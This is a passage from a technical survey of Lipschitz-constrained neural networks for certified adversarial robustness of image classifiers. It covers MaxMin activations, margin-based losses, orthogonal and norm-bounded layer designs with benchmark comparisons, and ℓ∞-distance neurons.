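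Trained networks show the same conflict. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST with a Lipschitz constant capped at 10, and the steepest slopes they measured on the training data were closer to 8. In the worst case, about 10% of the neurons were always on and therefore acted linearly.

The GroupSort activation divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin or MinMax and turns (u, v) into (max(u, v), min(u, v)). Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the activation vector in the forward pass and of the gradient in the backward pass, but it is nonlinear because the order depends on the input. For example, a network can compute |x| with MaxMin and two linear layers that each have a spectral norm of exactly 1. The first layer produces (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2,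 and the second layer, with weights (1, −1)/√2, returns |x|.

Anil and colleagues also tested how much of the allowed slope networks with different activations could use on cone-shaped functions, which have slope 1 everywhere except at the tip. A score of 1 means the network found the best possible function. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU scored 0.51, MaxMin 0.87 and sorting the whole layer 1.00. With seven layers, ReLU scored 0.60 and MaxMin 0.95. However, Anil and colleagues report that sorting whole layers is often harder to train.

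### What networks with a bounded constant can represent

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot approximate steeper functions, by design. The open question was whether it can approximate every function that satisfies the same constraint. Anil and colleagues proved a general criterion. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others on a closed and bounded region if it meets two conditions:

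- The maximum and the minimum of any two members also belong to the family.
- For any two points, and any two target values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some member takes those values there.

A single linear layer meets the second condition. GroupSort meets the first because two networks can run side by side and MaxMin can sort their outputs. However, placing two weight matrices side by side can raise the spectral norm above 1, so Anil and colleagues proved universality for a different constraint, under which the absolute weights in each row sum to at most 1 in every layer after the first. They left open whether universality also holds for GroupSort networks with bounded spectral norms, the kind ℓ2 certification usually relies on.

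Under the row-sum constraint, ReLU networks cannot approximate even |x| arbitrarily well. González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026), in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, worked out how large a MaxMin network has to be under this constraint. Approximating a function of q inputs to within an error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−q/α) weights, where α is the function's smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives it has. For α ≥ 1, the Lipschitz constant can stay below a fixed bound as the error shrinks. At α = 1, halving the error multiplies the number of weights by about 2^q. This worst-case count is far too large to be feasible for images with thousands of pixels, so universality alone does not explain why a network of practical size should do well on them.

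ReLU can also work if the layers are residual. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied layers of the form

x − τ Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²

which always have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With two inputs, W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer subtracts max(0, x₂ − x₁) from the second input and adds it to the first. The result is (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)), so a single residual ReLU layer can reproduce MaxMin exactly.

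Murari and colleagues proved that networks of these layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, given enough width and depth. The proof requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but doesn't explicitly limit the norm of the first linear map. Practical versions limit that norm to 1, and the theorem doesn't cover them. A second theorem does limit every layer. Its networks need only three more neurons per layer than there are inputs, but they have extra linear maps between the residual layers.

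The theory is less complete for multi-class classifiers, which have several outputs. Murari and colleagues show that similar networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks may have a Lipschitz constant above 1. Anil and colleagues have a full result for several outputs only in the ℓ∞ norm.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) shows that a single global constant can, in principle, certify as much as local constants, even though a function may be steep in places where no image lies. If local constants certify a classifier at radius ε on a finite set of points, then some function's global constant certifies the same points at the same radius. Any two of these points with different labels must lie more than 2ε apart, or their certified regions would meet. The new function gives every location the label of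 its nearest point, and its score is the distance to the nearest border between labels. The slope of this score never exceeds 1, and each of the original points is more than ε from a border, so the global constant certifies all of them. The theorem shows only that such a function exists. Training may not find it, and a function built around known points may not classify new ones correctly.

### Training for a large margin

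A bounded Lipschitz constant produces useful certificates only if training also enlarges the margins. In Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues choose a target radius c and add √2·c·L to every score except the correct class's before computing the loss. Suppose the correct class scores 2.0, the runner-up scores 1.7, L = 1 and c = 0.3. The runner-up's score becomes 1.7 + 0.424 = 2.124, so the loss is computed as if this correctly classified image were misclassified. L comes from the product bound, which is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by raising the margin, lowering L, or both.

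On the small MNIST network, this cut the slack in the product bound from a factor of 39.9 to 1.42 and raised the median certified ℓ2 radius from 0.012 to 1.02. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1.02 contains only an ℓ∞ cube of radius 0.036, whereas Wong and Kolter's much slower method certified most images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 with the same architecture. Results were weaker on a 16-layer residual network for photographs of house numbers, where accuracy under an attack of ℓ2 size 0.5 rose from 21% to 55% but the median certified radius was only about 0.03.

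Later losses differ mainly in how they distribute the pressure for larger margins. The hinge loss,

max(0, √2 · L · ε − margin)

is zero as soon as an image is certified at radius ε, so it puts no further pressure on that image. A smoother option subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature t, and applies cross-entropy. With m = √2·L·c and t = 1, this is the same as Lipschitz-margin training.

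The temperature matters because a small Lipschitz constant keeps the scores close together. With two classes, no offset and a margin of 0.4, the softmax function gives the correct class a probability of 60% at t = 1 and 98% at t = 0.1. At the higher temperature, the loss stays high on an image that is already safe at moderate radii, so training keeps pushing its margin up. This raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

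GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, turns certification into an extra class that means "abstain". When all scores share the constant L, its score is

abstain = runner-up's score + √2 · L · ε

In the example above, with ε = 0.3, the abstain score of 2.124 exceeds the top class's 2.0, so the network gives no answer. Any answer it does give is certified at radius ε. Two inputs within 2ε of each other therefore get the same answer if the network answers on both. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy with abstain as a label that is never correct, so an image has a low loss only if the network classifies it correctly and with enough margin. On MNIST, GloRo reached 63% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

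Two more recent losses refine these ideas. According to Brau and colleagues, EMMA (2023) adapts the offset to each image so that it requires the large margin against the closest competing class, rather than equally against all classes. The logit-annealing loss (2025) puts less weight on images whose margin is already well above the target, so the network can use its limited capacity on images whose margin it might still raise to the target.

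### Choosing the constant

Raising the Lipschitz constant has the same effect on the training loss as lowering the temperature. For example, a network with a constant of 10 and a temperature of 1 produces the same probabilities if it is scaled down to a constant of 1 and the temperature is lowered to 0.1. Training under a different constant changes the certified radii, as Chiron and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10, but rescaling a finished network does not, because the margin and the constant change by the same factor.

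| Lipschitz constant in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 23.0% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 13.5% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 1.6% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% | 1.2% |

A Lipschitz constant of 1, the usual default, is worse than 4 on every measure here because, at a temperature of 1, the network cannot separate the classes well. Most published methods avoid this by tuning the temperature instead of the constant.

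Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST) chooses the Lipschitz constant L automatically. After each pass through the training data, it finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on held-out images, then replaces L with L/T. This lowers L when the network is overconfident (T > 1) and raises it when the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other.

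The calibrated constant does not give the best robustness. Without an offset, LiST certifies far fewer images than a fixed constant of 4, and Chiron and colleagues report only 25.8% in a separate experiment with the same final constant. With an offset of 3, LiST roughly matches the fixed constant on both accuracies. Its advantage is that the network's confidence is also reliable and nobody has to search for L. Chiron and colleagues have not proved that the calibrated constant is unique, and its value depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

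### Errors in the software

The certificate is valid for the true Lipschitz constant, but a program can compute that constant incorrectly. In power iteration, u has length 1, so ‖Wu‖ cannot exceed the spectral norm, and stopping early gives an estimate that is too low. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 20 layers, the certified radius is 22% too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues, who built a formally verified certifier, found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code reported that a model was certifiably robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but more images had adversarial examples within that radius than this figure allows. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already given an error term that turns the estimate into an upper bound with high probability. A full singular value decomposition also avoids the problem but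 requires more computation. The newer Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too small instead of too large.

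## Orthogonal and norm-bounded layers

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction, certifying an image doesn't require estimating spectral norms. Brau and colleagues group the methods for building such layers by where the constraint enters. It can enter through a penalty in the loss, a formula inside the layer that turns any parameters into valid weights, or an optimiser whose steps never leave the set of valid weights. Most published layers use such a formula.

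### A penalty on the weights

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a term to the loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only if WᵀW = I, which means that W preserves the length of every vector. But minimizing the classification loss moves the weights away from this condition, so the trained layer is only close to orthogonal. Its spectral norm may be slightly above 1, which would invalidate a certificate that assumes a norm of 1.

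With a suitable step size, a gradient step on the penalty alone is

W ← W (I + ½(I − WᵀW))

Brau and colleagues point out that this is one round of Björck iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one. Each round changes a singular value σ, one of the factors by which W stretches perpendicular directions, to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. A value of 0.05 reaches only 0.17 in three rounds, so matrices that nearly flatten some direction need many more rounds. Running the iteration to convergence inside the layer enforces the constraint rather than just encouraging it. The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) reports that three rounds are often enough during training, and about 15 for the finished network.

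### Maps from free parameters to orthogonal matrices

A parameterised layer stores an unconstrained matrix V and multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix computed from V. Gradient descent can change V in any way, and the computed matrix stays orthogonal. After training, one can usually compute the orthogonal matrix once and store it. In the table, A stands for V − Vᵀ.

| Map | Formula | Why the result is orthogonal |
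|---|---|---|
| Björck iteration | repeat the update above, starting from V | every singular value approaches 1 |
| Polar factor | V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) | every singular value becomes exactly 1 |
| Cholesky | V(Lᵀ)⁻¹, with VᵀV = LLᵀ and L lower triangular | L⁻¹(LLᵀ)(Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I |
| Exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | the transpose is exp(−A), which is also the inverse |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | x − Ax and x + Ax have the same length |
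| Block reflector | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | it flips some directions and leaves all perpendicular ones alone |

Björck iteration converges to the polar factor, but computing that matrix directly requires a matrix square root. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino et al., 2024) uses the Cholesky map, which replaces the square root with a triangular factor that takes less computation to obtain.

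The exponential and the Cayley transform both rely on A being skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A). For such a matrix, Ax is perpendicular to x. By Pythagoras, x + Ax and x − Ax have the same length, and the Cayley transform maps one to the other. The inverse in the formula always exists because x + Ax is zero only if x is zero.

A small example, with matrices written row by row:

V = [0.3, 0.8; 0.3, −0.1]
A = V − Vᵀ = [0, 0.5; −0.5, 0]
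I − A = [1, −0.5; 0.5, 1]
(I + A)⁻¹ = [0.8, −0.4; 0.4, 0.8]
(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6]

The result is a rotation by about 53 degrees. It sends (3, 4) to (−1.4, 4.8), and both vectors have length 5.

Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with −1 among its eigenvalues. In two dimensions, replacing 0.5 with a larger number brings the rotation closer to a half-turn but never reaches it, and the transform cannot produce reflections. The exponential can produce the half-turn but not reflections.

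*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the block reflector layer, called BRO. Its matrix V has fewer columns than rows, and the layer flips the sign of every vector in the space spanned by V's columns. With the single column (1, 2), it gives [0.6, −0.8; −0.8, −0.6], a reflection. A square invertible V would be useless because the result would always be −I. A narrow V also saves computation, since the matrix to invert has only as many rows as V has columns. Lai and colleagues used a V with between an eighth and a half as many columns as rows. One BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but stacked layers can represent more of them. For example, two reflections in a row make a rotation.

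Layers that change the number of channels need a rectangular matrix. A common solution is to build a square orthogonal matrix and remove the surplus rows or columns. A layer that adds channels then still preserves the length of every input vector, while one that removes channels maps some directions to zero but never increases a vector's length.

### Moving along the set of orthogonal matrices

Training with these maps requires evaluating and differentiating them at every step. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider this overhead a major reason why Lipschitz-based certification has not scaled. Manifold optimisation avoids the map by starting with an orthogonal W and updating it directly.

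An ordinary gradient step would break orthogonality. The optimiser therefore first removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices. What remains is a step of the form WA, with A skew-symmetric. Adding this step in a straight line still stretches every vector slightly. In two dimensions, if the off-diagonal entries of A are ±0.1, the stretch is 0.5% per step and 64% after a hundred steps. The optimiser avoids this by following the curve:

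W ← W · exp(A)

The new W is orthogonal because it is a product of two orthogonal matrices. A Cayley transform or a polar factor can replace the exponential. The landing algorithm of Ablin and Peyré (2022) instead lets the weights leave the set of orthogonal matrices and gradually brings them back.

This approach works for matrices, but Brau and colleagues know of no such update that acts directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt avoids the problem by using no convolutions.

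### Why convolutions are harder

A convolution is also a linear map, but for a 32 × 32 feature map with 64 channels, its full matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, all filled from the same small kernel. Making the kernel orthogonal is not enough to make the convolution orthogonal, because the patches the kernel covers at neighbouring positions overlap.

A convolution can change the length of its input even when its kernel has length 1. The kernel (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but it multiplies a constant one-dimensional signal by 1.4 and shrinks a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 to a fifth of its size. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, a small kernel preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign.

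With several channels there is more freedom, because different combinations of channels can shift differently. BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterisation, 2019) builds on this. It splits the channel space into two perpendicular parts with a projection N and computes, at each position i,

yᵢ = N xᵢ + (I − N) xᵢ₊₁

BCOP builds a k × k convolution kernel by composing an orthogonal matrix with k − 1 horizontal and k − 1 vertical steps. Each step splits its input into two perpendicular parts and shifts one of them by one pixel. The parts remain perpendicular, so the total length does not change. A 3 × 3 kernel therefore takes five matrices, each orthogonalised by Björck iteration. The product is a standard kernel, so the finished network can run as fast as an unconstrained one. However, BCOP has too few parameters to represent every orthogonal convolution.

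Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC, 2021) carries the exponential over to convolutions. It makes the kernel skew-symmetric and applies it repeatedly:

x + L⋆x + (L⋆L⋆x)/2 + (L⋆L⋆L⋆x)/6 + …

The published version of SOC uses five terms in training and twelve at test time. It scales the kernel to a spectral norm of about 1. If the norm is at most 1, the omitted terms amount to at most 1% of the input's length in training and a negligible fraction at test time. Each term requires another convolution, so SOC is slow even after training.

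### Working in the frequency domain

A Fourier transform turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate multiplication at each frequency, where a small complex matrix multiplies the vector of channel values. If all these matrices preserve length, so does the convolution, because the Fourier transform does too. Any map that produces orthogonal matrices for dense layers can therefore work on convolutions, one frequency at a time. The Cayley layer uses the Cayley transform, LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) uses the polar factor, and BRO uses the block reflector.

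For the kernel (0.6, 0.8), the two factors computed above, 1.4 and 0.2, are its strengths at the lowest and highest frequencies. The polar factor divides the value at every frequency by its magnitude, so every strength becomes 1. In pixel space, the corrected kernel generally spreads over the whole signal instead of two entries. Applying it directly would take far too much computation, so these layers apply it in the frequency domain, which requires a forward and an inverse Fourier transform on each run.

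Training takes even more computation. A 32 × 32 feature map has 1,024 frequencies, and a 224 × 224 one has 50,176. Symmetry halves the number of matrices to process, but the computation for each grows with the cube of the number of channels. BRO reduces this computation by using a narrow V. LOT needs many matrix products per frequency because it finds the inverse square root by Newton's method. Lai and colleagues found that this iteration can also fail numerically, producing a non-orthogonal layer with a common random initialisation.

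Wrap-around edges mix the left side of an image with the right. LOT and BRO reduce this by padding the image with zeros and cropping the output. Cropping cannot increase a vector's norm, so the certificates remain valid.

### Explicit kernels for modern networks

Modern networks often use a stride s greater than 1, moving the kernel s pixels at a time, which makes the output smaller than the input. Most orthogonal layers imitate this by regrouping each s × s block of pixels into s² times as many channels. The computation needed to enforce orthogonality grows with the cube of the number of channels, so regrouping multiplies it by s⁶, or 64 for a stride of 2.

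*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) avoids the regrouping with a method called AOC. When a kernel is exactly as wide as the stride, its positions do not overlap, so reshaping an orthogonal matrix into a kernel does give an orthogonal convolution. AOC composes such a kernel with a BCOP kernel, merging the two into one before applying it to the image. For example, two 2 × 2 kernels make a 3 × 3 kernel with a stride of 2. The method also covers dilated convolutions, grouped convolutions and the transposed convolutions that enlarge an image.

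They timed the layers in a 34-layer residual network on 224 × 224 images, in batches of 128. The figures are multiples of those for ordinary convolutions.

| Layer | Training time | Training memory | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOC | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| BCOP, original code | 2.85 | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| Cayley | 4.27 | 4.07 | 4.94 |
| SOC | 4.86 | 2.73 | 8.55 |

AOC's extra computation does not depend on the number or size of the images, so the relative slowdown shrinks as batches grow. With batches of 512, training takes 1.13 times as long as ordinary training.

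AOC is no more expressive than BCOP, but its speed makes larger networks practical. The original BCOP network, with 2.6 million parameters, certified 58.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, while an AOC network with 41.3 million parameters certified 64.3%. A small AOC network trained with a loss tuned for clean accuracy classified 91.5% of images correctly but certified none at that radius. Orthogonal layers evidently allow high clean accuracy, but it falls when the network is also trained for large margins.

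### Layers that may shrink but never stretch

A layer can be 1-Lipschitz without being orthogonal. In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, Prach and Lampert (2022) construct such a layer, called AOL, just by dividing each column of V by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of VᵀV.

For V = [1, 1; 0, 1], the product VᵀV is [1, 1; 1, 2], with row sums 2 and 3. Dividing the columns of V by the square roots of these sums gives [0.71, 0.58; 0, 0.58]. This matrix lengthens no vector but shrinks some to 0.41 of their length. If the columns of V are perpendicular, the row sums are their squared lengths, and the rescaled matrix is exactly orthogonal. The more the columns overlap, the more the rescaling shrinks them, which favors perpendicular columns during training.

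Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, started from a different idea. If two points both move downhill on the same convex surface, in small enough steps, they never move further apart. Their convex potential layer (CPL) takes one such step:

x − (2/‖W‖²) · W ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

This is the residual layer from the approximation theorems of Murari and colleagues, with the longest step they allow.

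Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, showed that one condition underlies these layers. Let T be a diagonal matrix with positive entries T₁, T₂ and so on, such that

‖Wv‖² ≤ Σ Tᵢ vᵢ² for every vector v

Equivalently, T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues, which is a semidefinite condition. When it holds, the linear layer W T^(−1/2) x + b and the residual layer x − 2W T⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b) are both 1-Lipschitz. Different choices of T give the known layers.

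| Entries of T | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| all equal to ‖W‖² | division by the spectral norm | CPL |
| row sums of the absolute values of WᵀW | AOL | SLL, in its simplest form |
| all equal to 1, with W orthogonal | orthogonal layer | a residual version of it |

The row sums are a valid choice because, by Gershgorin's theorem, a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz layer) multiplies the j-th term of the i-th sum by qⱼ/qᵢ, where the qᵢ are learned positive numbers, so training can adjust T.

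The linear case follows directly from the condition. For the residual layer, let u be a change in the input and v the resulting change in the ReLU outputs. ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so each vᵢ has the same sign as (Wᵀu)ᵢ and is no larger, and therefore

vᵢ² ≤ vᵢ (Wᵀu)ᵢ

The squared change in the layer's output is

‖u‖² − 4 Σ vᵢ(Wᵀu)ᵢ/Tᵢ + 4‖W T⁻¹v‖²

The condition on T bounds the last term by 4 Σ vᵢ²/Tᵢ, and the slope inequality ensures that the middle term subtracts at least that much. The output therefore changes by no more than the input. Bounding the two branches of a CPL layer separately would give a Lipschitz bound of 3 instead of 1.

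The slope inequality comes from LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. LipSDP takes a trained network, collects these inequalities for its neurons, and uses a numerical solver to find the smallest Lipschitz bound that follows from them. Such solvers are too slow for large networks. Araujo and colleagues instead looked for solutions written as formulas, so that the layer satisfies the condition for any weights.

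The Sandwich layer, which Wang and Manchester proposed in 2023, is another solution of this kind. Without its learned rescaling, it computes

√2 · Gᵀ ReLU(√2 · Hx + b), where GGᵀ + HHᵀ = I

An extended Cayley transform produces G and H. The slope inequality now gives ‖v‖² ≤ √2 · u·(Hᵀv), and the squared change in the output is

2‖Gᵀv‖² = 2‖v‖² − 2‖Hᵀv‖² ≤ ‖u‖² − ‖u − √2 · Hᵀv‖² ≤ ‖u‖²

Multiplying the norms of the two linear maps could give a bound as high as 2, so the joint condition allows weights that separate limits on each map would rule out.

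These proofs apply only to activations that act on one neuron at a time, so they do not cover MaxMin inside the layer. Designers can still place MaxMin between such layers, which improved CPL and SLL in preliminary experiments in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024).

### How the layers compare

Published results for these layers come from networks that differ greatly in size and training time, so Prach and colleagues trained seven of the layers in the same convolutional architecture, with the same loss and training time (24 hours on one graphics card). They tested up to four network sizes, from about 1.5 to 100 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each. The table shows certified accuracy (%) at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 for the best size. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Imagenette has larger photographs in ten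 classes.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

The methods differed more in speed and memory use than in accuracy. CPL trained only slightly more slowly than ordinary convolutions, and SOC took about three times as long. Cayley, LOT and BCOP were much slower, and the largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB of memory. Once trained, AOL and BCOP networks ran as fast as ordinary ones. The second-largest networks usually did best, because the largest ones processed less training data in 24 hours.

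Prach and colleagues found that layers with a built-in skip connection (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better, as did those that start out as the identity (AOL and LOT). BCOP and Cayley have neither feature. Orthogonality does not explain the ranking, as the study found no sign that layers which can shrink their input have vanishing gradients. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson note that AOL, CPL and SLL layers end up nearly orthogonal, so the distinction between orthogonal and norm-bounded layers may also matter less after training.

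Lai and colleagues compared convolutional layers in a stronger set-up. They took LiResNet, a residual network for certified robustness, added four million CIFAR-10-like images from a generative model to the training data, and then swapped only the convolutional layers. "Regularised" means LiResNet's own convolutions, whose spectral norms are estimated by power iteration and kept low by the loss. Accuracies are in per cent.

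| Layer | Convolutional layers | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 12 | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| SOC | 12 | 83M | 86.6 | 78.2 | 67.0 | 54.1 |
| Regularised | 12 | 83M | 86.7 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
| Cayley | 6 | 68M | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| SLL | 12 | 83M | 85.6 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68M | 85.4 | 76.6 | 65.7 | 53.3 |
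| LOT | 2 | 59M | 85.7 | 76.4 | 65.1 | 52.2 |

At a radius of 36/255, the best and worst layers differ by less than two points, although memory limits restricted LOT to two convolutional layers and Cayley and Cholesky to six. The training data made a much bigger difference. Lai and colleagues' best network reached 70.6% certified accuracy at this radius without generated images and almost eight points more with them.

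Implementation errors can matter as much as the choice of layer. Araujo and colleagues added an erratum in October 2023 because a bug in their code had made the original SLL results inaccurate. In *Orthogonium*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) collected many of these layers in one software library and tested them by computing singular values directly. They found that the published code for HouseHolder, a length-preserving activation, lacked a factor of 1/√2. This made its Lipschitz constant √2 instead of 1, so the certified radii of a network that used it even once could be up to 41% too large.

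The layers reach similar accuracy under a common recipe, so efficiency and reliability are better grounds for choosing one. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL in general, SOC where compute is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP where predictions must be fast. AOC now strengthens the case for explicit kernels, especially on large images, where frequency-domain layers become computationally demanding. BRO is a good option on small images. It had the best results in Lai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, and it has no iteration that could stop too early. A more efficient layer leaves compute for a larger network or more training data, which have so far raised certified accuracy more than changing the layer has.

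## Networks built for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms

Orthogonal and norm-bounded layers limit how much a change can grow in Euclidean length. This gives little protection against ℓ∞ changes, because an attacker who shifts each of d inputs by ε changes the input by ε√d in Euclidean length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, four times the largest radius in the comparisons of ℓ2 layers. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43 for a CIFAR-10 image, but 3.04 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Randomized smoothing has a similar limit, and *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that it cannot give useful ℓ∞ certificates at radii much larger than 1/√d.

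### Why matrix layers fail in the ℓ∞ norm

One could instead constrain ordinary layers in the ℓ∞ norm. A matrix layer is 1-Lipschitz in this norm if the absolute values of the weights in each row sum to at most 1. The attacker can change all inputs at once, so a neuron that uses many inputs can give each only a small weight.

Zhang and colleagues showed how much this costs with tasks on black-and-white images, where every pixel is 0 or 1. Suppose the task is to tell whether any of d pixels is white. Any two different images are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞, so a classifier could in principle certify all of them at radius 0.5. A network of constrained matrix layers cannot come close:

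1. Start from the all-black image and switch on one pixel at a time, which gives d new images. Switching on pixel i changes a first-layer neuron's weighted sum by |wᵢ|, so over all d images the changes total at most 1.
2. An activation with slope at most 1 cannot enlarge these changes.
3. A neuron in the next layer combines the earlier neurons with absolute weights that sum to at most 1, so its own changes also total at most 1. The same holds at every later layer.
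4. The changes in the two class scores therefore total at most 2 over the d images, and for at least one image they add up to at most 2/d. If the network classifies both that image and the all-black one correctly, their margins add up to at most 2/d, so one margin is at most 1/d.

The certified radius is half the margin, so the network cannot certify both images at a radius above 1/(2d), which is about 0.0006 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The same limit holds for networks of any depth and width, on every task whose answer depends only on the number of white pixels, unless the answer is always the same.

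Gradient attenuation, which Anil and colleagues blamed for ReLU's weakness, cannot be the whole explanation, because the limit also applies to the absolute value, which preserves gradients. MaxMin avoids the limit by comparing neurons with each other, but only in pairs, so a MaxMin network needs more than ten layers to compute the largest of 784 inputs. With four layers, the most that earlier work had used, it is off by at least 0.495 on some input, while always answering 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a MaxMin network classified 97% of clean images correctly but certified only 2%.

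### Neurons that measure distance

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum with a distance. Their ℓ∞-distance neuron stores a point w and a constant b, and computes

output = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

By the triangle inequality,

‖x′ − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x − w‖∞ + ‖x′ − x‖∞
‖x − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x′ − w‖∞ + ‖x′ − x‖∞

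so the outputs at x and x′ differ by at most ‖x′ − x‖∞, and the neuron is 1-Lipschitz. No output of a layer can move further than this, so a layer of these neurons is also 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and so is any stack of layers. The distance is already nonlinear, so the network needs no activation function. Its last layer has one neuron per class, and the class with the smallest output wins.

For x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), w = (0.7, 0.3, 0.1) and b = 0, the gaps are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, so the output is 0.6. If an attacker moves every input 0.1 further from w, the gaps become 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, and the output rises by 0.1. With w = (−1, −1, −1) and b = −1, the neuron returns the largest input, since max(1.2, 1.9, 1.5) − 1 = 0.9. Comparing that output with 0.5 solves the white-pixel task at the full radius of 0.5. Two layers of distance neurons can represent any yes-or-no function of black-and-white pixels.

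They are also enough to build a nearest-neighbour classifier like the one in Leino and colleagues' theorem on global constants, as *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proves. Each first-layer neuron stores one image as its w, and the second layer finds the nearest stored image of each class. If images with different labels are always more than 2r apart, the network certifies every stored image at radius r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times 8/255. Like that theorem, this result guarantees nothing about new images.

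### Training with a smoother distance

The maximum makes these networks hard to train. In the example, only the second weight affects the output, so the other two receive a gradient of zero. A neuron with 3,072 inputs typically gets a nonzero gradient for only one weight per image. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network this way from random weights, a full pass through the data updated fewer than 1% of its parameters.

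They instead began with the ℓp distance,

output = (Σ |xᵢ − wᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) + b

which approaches the largest gap as p grows. At p = 8, the example gives 0.618 instead of 0.6, and the gradients for the three weights have sizes 0.23, 0.81 and 0.05 instead of 0, 1 and 0. Training started at p = 8, raised p gradually to 1,000, and used the exact maximum for the last few passes.

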